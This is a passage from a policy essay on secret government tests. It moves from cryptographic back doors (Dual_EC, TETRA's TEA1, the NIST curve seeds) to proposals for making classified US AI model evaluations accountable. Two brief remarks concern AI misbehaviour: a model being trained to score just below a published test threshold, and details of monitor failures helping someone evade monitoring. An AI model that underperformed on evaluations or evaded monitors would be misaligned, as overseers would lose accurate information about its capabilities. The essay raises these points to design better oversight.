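4. Use the next output to identify the right candidate, then predict everything the generator produces from then on.

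Someone who chose P and Q could easily have picked *e* first. Anyone else would have to calculate *e* from the two points, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. So outsiders could see that a back door was possible, but not whether anyone knew *e*.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, taking care not to accuse the NSA of knowing *e*. The generator stayed in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, summarise the reports as describing a $250 million-a-year programme to make systems exploitable, with Dual_EC as an example. NIST advised people that month to stop using the generator, and withdrew it in April 2014. Nobody has published *e*, so the back door is still only suspected, but hardly any cryptographer doubts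 it.

FIPS 140 validation offered no protection. The Dual_EC standard explained how users could generate their own points, but products seeking validation had to use the ones it listed. Validation doesn't show that a standard is sound, and it didn't always show that a product followed the standard. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that the Dual_EC code in their validated module had a bug that stopped it from working at all, even though the module had passed the required tests.

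Openness did help, because outsiders found the problem within about a year of publication. What they lacked was the authority to get it fixed.

### TETRA radio

Police forces, ambulance services and utilities in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced in 1995. ETSI disclosed TETRA's ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed confidentiality agreements, so the customers' experts usually couldn't examine them.

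In July 2023 Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security company, announced that it had broken into a TETRA radio, extracted the ciphers and found serious flaws. The worst was in TEA1, a cipher for commercial users and for export. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits, so an attacker has to try about 4 billion keys instead of 1.2 trillion trillion. An ordinary computer can try 4 billion in minutes. Midnight Blue called this a deliberate back door. ETSI rejected the term and said that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. Either way, a utility that had bought radios with an "80-bit key" had less protection than even DES would have given it.

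The researchers found no such shortening in TEA2, the cipher for European emergency services. Another flaw, in how radios get the time from the network, affected every cipher in the family. ETSI had kept TEA1 and TEA2 secret in the same way, so customers could not tell the weak cipher from the strong one. In November 2023 ETSI agreed to publish all the ciphers in the family.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

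People had the same doubts about Dual_EC and about a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet relies on. NIST published the curves in a 2000 standard for digital signatures. Each came with a 20-byte "seed" that anyone could hash to check one of the curve's parameters. The hash prevents a designer from choosing a weak curve and working backwards to a seed, but the designer could still try huge numbers of seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve.

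Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". According to Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023), Solinas, who died in early 2023, had later tried to reconstruct the seeds but couldn't remember the phrase.

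Most specialists weren't worried. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than 15 years. But in 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone free to choose among 2⁷⁰ seeds could aim for a small, hypothetical class of weak curves. Bernstein had an interest in the question because he had designed a competing curve, but that doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

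The joke turned out to be a false memory. In October 2026 a team from Anthropic used its Claude model to show that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA's programmer had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it with his own program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). Starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and repeatedly drawing 20-byte strings produces the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, on the 1,842nd draw.

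This also limits how many curves the NSA could have chosen from. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously allows for any of the first 16 suitable curves after each starting time, which makes about a billion possibilities, or 2³⁰. A designer with a billion tries could expect to find a weak curve only if at least one curve in a billion were weak, and researchers have had more than 25 years to find a weakness that common. The method Bernstein and Lange described would have needed about a trillion times as many choices.

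The generator produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda can't find the rule that excluded the others. The exclusions may have been caused by a bug, and the allowance of 16 curves accounts for them. He now says he would recommend these curves over Bernstein's.

People suspected the seeds and the DES tables for years, though both were harmless. Meanwhile, TEA1's buyers trusted a weak cipher for almost three decades. Outsiders can't tell whether an undisclosed reason is a classified technique, a forgotten clock setting or a 32-bit key. Knowing who made a component doesn't help much either, since the NSA supplied both the sound seeds and the suspect points in Dual_EC.

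A better clue is whether a flaw would hurt the agency itself. The NSA has good reason to be strict when it certifies equipment for American secrets. But a back door like the one in Dual_EC works only for someone who knows *e*, so the agency could have let its own side use the generator without much fear. The same question applies when the NSA judges AI models, since it is also a customer for them.

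The doubt about the seeds would have been easy to prevent. The five curves for ordinary use needed five starting times, and if someone at the NSA had written those down, anyone could have rerun the generator in 2000. Publishing the times would have revealed nothing, since the seeds were already public. An AI evaluator usually can't publish its test items, but it can record how and when it chose them while the people who did it still remember.

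## Giving the public grounds to trust or dispute a secret verdict

Most of the people pressing the US government about its secret tests want to know what rules officials follow, who makes the decisions and how a company can object, but they haven't asked to see the test questions.

### What outsiders have asked for and received

On 3 August 2026, two days after the agencies' deadline, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials nine questions in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked what standards determine whether a model is a security risk, which laws allow the government to restrict one, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how a company could rebut a finding, including what notice it would get, whether it could present technical evidence and where it could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer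 within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The senators' main argument was that customers may choose a Chinese model if they can lose an American one overnight for reasons nobody will explain. As evidence, they wrote that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 suspension. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but it's plausible that customers dislike sudden shutdowns. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators were still seeking answers, this time about industry's influence on the framework.

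Some conservatives want more openness too. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed a letter to Trump on 9 September with consumer groups such as Public Citizen. The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework but insisted on seeing its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

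The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gives the group's view that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, without oversight from Congress. Two weeks after the suit, the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

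The group then narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms for companies joining Gold Eagle, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It wasn't asking for test items or the threshold. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the withheld records.

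| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privilege |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 records, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

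The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The privilege claims cover communications with the president, internal deliberations and legal advice. The 2015 cybersecurity law mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government, so it isn't obvious how it covers a framework that officials wrote themselves.

The claim about the partners is easier to accept. Officials say they worked from companies' confidential customer lists, and a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model would be useful to thieves. But neither reason explains why the rules for choosing partners have to be secret.

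The national security claim is odd for the framework, because the exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since. US rules allow that even after a records request, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. Or only part of it may be classified, in which case the government would normally release the rest, but the government says that no part can be separated. A judge can read the pages in private and decide, though judges usually defer to agencies on classification. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

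Outsiders still learned from this refusal that the records about trusted partners start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials therefore seem to have been approving early customers before they had finished the rules.

### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. For the testing, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released.

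SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor, but it's still a discussion draft, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a narrower bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

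### Assessors who don't make the decision

Mingyan (Iris) Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October, proposed a change that wouldn't need a new regulator. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it. Federally funded research centres would run the tests instead. These are nonprofit or university-run institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's security centre, that already do classified work. The full proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, works like this:

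1. The agencies write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. When a developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the test to a research centre, and the developer gives the centre access.
3. The centre runs the test on isolated machines and keeps the full logs and code.
4. It reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined. The report also covers the method and its limitations.
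5. The NSA's director reads the report and makes the decision.

Assessors like these could catch bad prompting and scoring errors. The "undetermined" option is an improvement because it lets them admit that a score is too close to the threshold to call. If the director overruled them, there would be a record. Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, but acknowledges that a reliable figure would need a formal estimate. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days.

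The centres take money from the government but not from AI companies. All four that Liu names have sponsors among the agencies carrying out the order, and one, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long worked for the NSA. So they would be independent of the vendor but much less so of the NSA's director. They would also be running a benchmark they hadn't written, and if its answer key were wrong, they could produce a wrong score even if they ran the test carefully. It would help to let them challenge items and send their disagreements straight to Congress, as DOT&E can with weapons.

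Liu uses FedRAMP as a model, the programme in which outside assessors check cloud services and federal officials decide whether to use them. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so anyone can see what the assessors were supposed to check.

The White House has meanwhile turned to auditors with the opposite conflict of interest, since the companies they audit choose and pay them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor inside a company may learn far more about a model than a government tester can in a month, but couldn't check a classified score without a clearance and access to the test.

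### Watchdogs who can already see secrets

Some officials could already examine the programme under existing law. The NSA has its own inspector general, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. An inspector general can interview staff, read the logs and find out whether someone changed a score or classified a document to hide a mistake. This requires little beyond staff time. Inspectors general are a less reliable protection than they used to be, because the president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's.

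The Government Accountability Office has a good record with secret tests. Its auditors showed that the Army had little evidence for its claims about the Patriot missile, and they published their findings without revealing the missile's weaknesses. But the law limits their power to demand records about foreign intelligence work, and the NSA might argue that its AI tests count as such work. Audits also tend to take many months, so vendors might have replaced every model in an audit by the time it was published. Any fault it found in the testing process would still be worth knowing about.

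The congressional intelligence committees can ask for classified briefings, and their members can at least tell the public whether they are satisfied. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate's committee, signed the August letter, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Either he hadn't received the answers in private, or he had and wanted them on the public record. Either would suggest that briefings alone aren't enough. A briefing also wouldn't reveal a bug in a scoring program unless someone with the right skills had read the program.

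### Published criteria with secret items

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the classified process with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, the government publishes its criteria, takes public comment and keeps records that outsiders can eventually review.

An evaluator could publish the criteria for a hacking test without publishing any test items. For example, it might announce that a model is covered if it breaks into at least 5 of 10 defended company networks, each within 24 hours and without human help. A vendor could then build ten networks of its own and estimate how its model would score, and a university could do the same once the model was on sale. If several outside groups tested the model and it broke into none of their networks, they would have good reason to question an official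 verdict that it was covered, though they would have to allow for differences in difficulty and for safeguards that the government's testers had removed.

Published criteria also make favouritism easier to spot, because officials can't quietly apply a tougher standard to a company they dislike. But a vendor might use them to train its model to stop just short of five networks. The evaluator would need hidden variations in the test to catch this.

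Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after taking public comments. A small water utility could then check whether it qualifies without needing contacts at the White House. Liu gives the example of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear rules for membership. Its first members were mostly very large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and CISA's own advisers later told it to explain how to join.

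### Sealing the test in advance

An evaluator can also prove that it didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. It would use the same kind of hash that identifies a model's weights:

1. Before receiving the model, the evaluator puts the items, answer key, scoring program, settings and threshold into one file.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and hashes the result with a standard public method such as SHA-256. This gives a short fingerprint.
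3. It publishes the fingerprint with the date and a test number, and locks the file away.
4. It runs the test and scores it with the sealed program.
5. Later, it opens the seal by giving the file and the random number to a cleared auditor, or by publishing them once they are no longer secret. The auditor hashes the file again. If the fingerprints match, nobody has altered it.

The random number stops people from guessing what was hashed. If the evaluator hashed only the threshold, and it was a whole percentage, anyone could hash the numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a secret 256-bit random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

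Sealing would expose an official who moved the threshold to spare a favoured company, or a team that dropped awkward items from the score, much as the contractors did with data after the missile-defence test of June 1997. An error in the answer key would go undetected because the evaluator would have sealed it too. Sealing also can't prove that the evaluator ran the test honestly, so the auditor needs the logs as well.

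The evaluator could cheat by sealing ten files with ten different thresholds and later opening the convenient one. To prevent this, each test needs a number and a single published fingerprint.

The evaluator can reveal a retired puzzle while keeping a dangerous item sealed if it gives each item its own random number and fingerprint, then hashes all those fingerprints together into the one it publishes. A cleared auditor who is short of time could open a random sample of items. If 20 of 200 items are faulty, a random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

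The hashing takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Keeping the file intact for years is harder, because losing the random number or changing a single character would make the seal impossible to verify.

### Letting secrets expire

US classification rules already require officials to choose a date or event for declassifying information. If they can't settle on an earlier one, the default is 10 years, which they can extend to 25 for sensitive material. Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document sooner.

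Releasing officials' reasoning after ten years would not help a customer choosing a model this month, but it could still affect how officials behave, because people who expect historians to read their reasoning have some incentive to write down good reasons. Coppersmith's account of the DES tables came out two decades after they were designed and settled an argument that had lasted almost as long.

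Tying declassification to events would work better for AI than tying it to dates. An evaluator could declassify a test item about a software flaw once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw and most users have installed the fix. It could release the verdict on a model when the vendor starts selling the model or abandons it. Experts have to spend time checking each release for remaining secrets, and some items, such as those on nuclear design, may have to stay secret indefinitely.

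### A trusted reader for the blacked-out pages

A quicker option is to let one trusted outsider read the unredacted evidence and publish an opinion on it.

Suppose a vendor claims that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model, but leaves several examples out of its public report. A reader who sees those examples could say, without describing them, that they make the monitoring look weaker than the published evidence does.

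The public still couldn't see the examples, but it would learn whether they were favorable or unfavorable. That wouldn't prove the vendor had a bad motive for withholding them, since details of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it.

A government could have an outside reader examine a secret test and publish an opinion on it, which is roughly what five outside reviewers did for Skipjack in 1993. The reader would need a clearance, full access and a promise that the agency will remove only secrets, not criticism, from the published opinion. Ideally, somebody other than the agency would choose the reader. The review mainly requires the reader's time. Its main weakness is that the reader can only judge the material the agency hands over, so the opinion should list what the reader asked for and didn't get.

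### The vendor's right to answer

A vendor usually knows its model better than anyone, so it may spot an error that outside reviewers miss, but only if it knows roughly what the evidence is.

The closest legal precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy uses for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell, without showing it the evidence. A federal appeals court ruled that this had deprived Ralls of property without due process. Ralls was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence behind the decision and to a chance to rebut it. The government could withhold the classified evidence, and the court didn't review whether the president's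 security judgement was correct. The two sides settled in 2015.

It's unclear how much *Ralls* would help an AI company. Ralls already owned the wind farms, but a company that agrees to delay a model under a voluntary programme hasn't obviously lost any property. A company that the government orders to stop selling a finished model has a better argument. But a court might not treat permission to export as property, and export-control decisions are exempt from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court.

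Still, it's a sensible rule for an evaluator to follow voluntarily. If nothing in the Amazon report that apparently prompted the Fable 5 suspension was classified, the government could have sent it to Anthropic along with the order. When most of the evidence is classified, a vendor gets little from the rule unless someone also writes an unclassified summary.

Banks have disputed a different kind of secret test. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed publishes the scenario and the banks' results, but for years it withheld the full details of the models it used to estimate losses. The banks knew the test questions but not exactly how the Fed scored the answers, roughly the reverse of a secret AI test.

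The Fed worried that a bank with the full models would arrange its loans to score well without becoming any safer. The banks replied that they couldn't plan for a requirement they couldn't calculate. In December 2024, a day after the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on the models, banking and business groups sued, arguing that it was imposing binding requirements without allowing such comment. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and taking comments on them and on the scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the plan because he thought it would make the test easier to game.

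Barr may be right about that, and the argument for secrecy is even stronger for dangerous test items. But the banks had a useful remedy even while the models were secret. A bank that thinks its result is wrong has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider. Goldman Sachs did so in 2024. It didn't need the whole model to point out that the Fed had misjudged some of its expenses, and the Fed lowered the bank's extra capital requirement from 6.4% to 6.2%.

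An AI evaluator could offer a similar review. It would send the vendor written notice with the unclassified evidence and allow perhaps a week for a reply. Someone who hadn't worked on the original test would then consider the reply. In an emergency, the government could restrict the model first and hold the review immediately afterwards. The senators had asked for most of this in August, along with criteria for distinguishing an isolated bypass from a danger that nobody can fix.

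### Questions to ask about a secret verdict

Someone who hears that a model has passed or failed a secret test can ask the questions below. The fewer of them anyone can answer, the less the verdict should change that person's mind.

- **Who is making the claim?** A published document or a named official with direct knowledge is better evidence than an anonymous source or someone repeating a conversation.
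- **What did the model actually do?** Finding a flaw is much less than breaking into a system, and "met the threshold" could mean by one point or by forty.
- **Which version did they test?** A model with its safeguards removed can do things that customers can't make it do, and the vendor may have changed it since.
- **Did officials fix the pass mark before the test?** A sealed fingerprint from before the test is good evidence that they did. An assurance afterwards is weaker.
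- **How many items were there, and how close was the score?** An evaluator can usually answer this without revealing a question.
- **Who else has checked the result?** It matters what they saw, who chose them and who pays them.
- **Has the vendor seen the evidence and replied?** Its silence may only mean that it isn't allowed to speak.
- **Who gains from the verdict?** The evaluator may also want to use the model, and the vendor may be pleased to hear it called dangerously powerful.
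- **Can anyone test the same ability in public?** If the model is on sale, independent results on similar tasks may tell a reader more than the announcement does.
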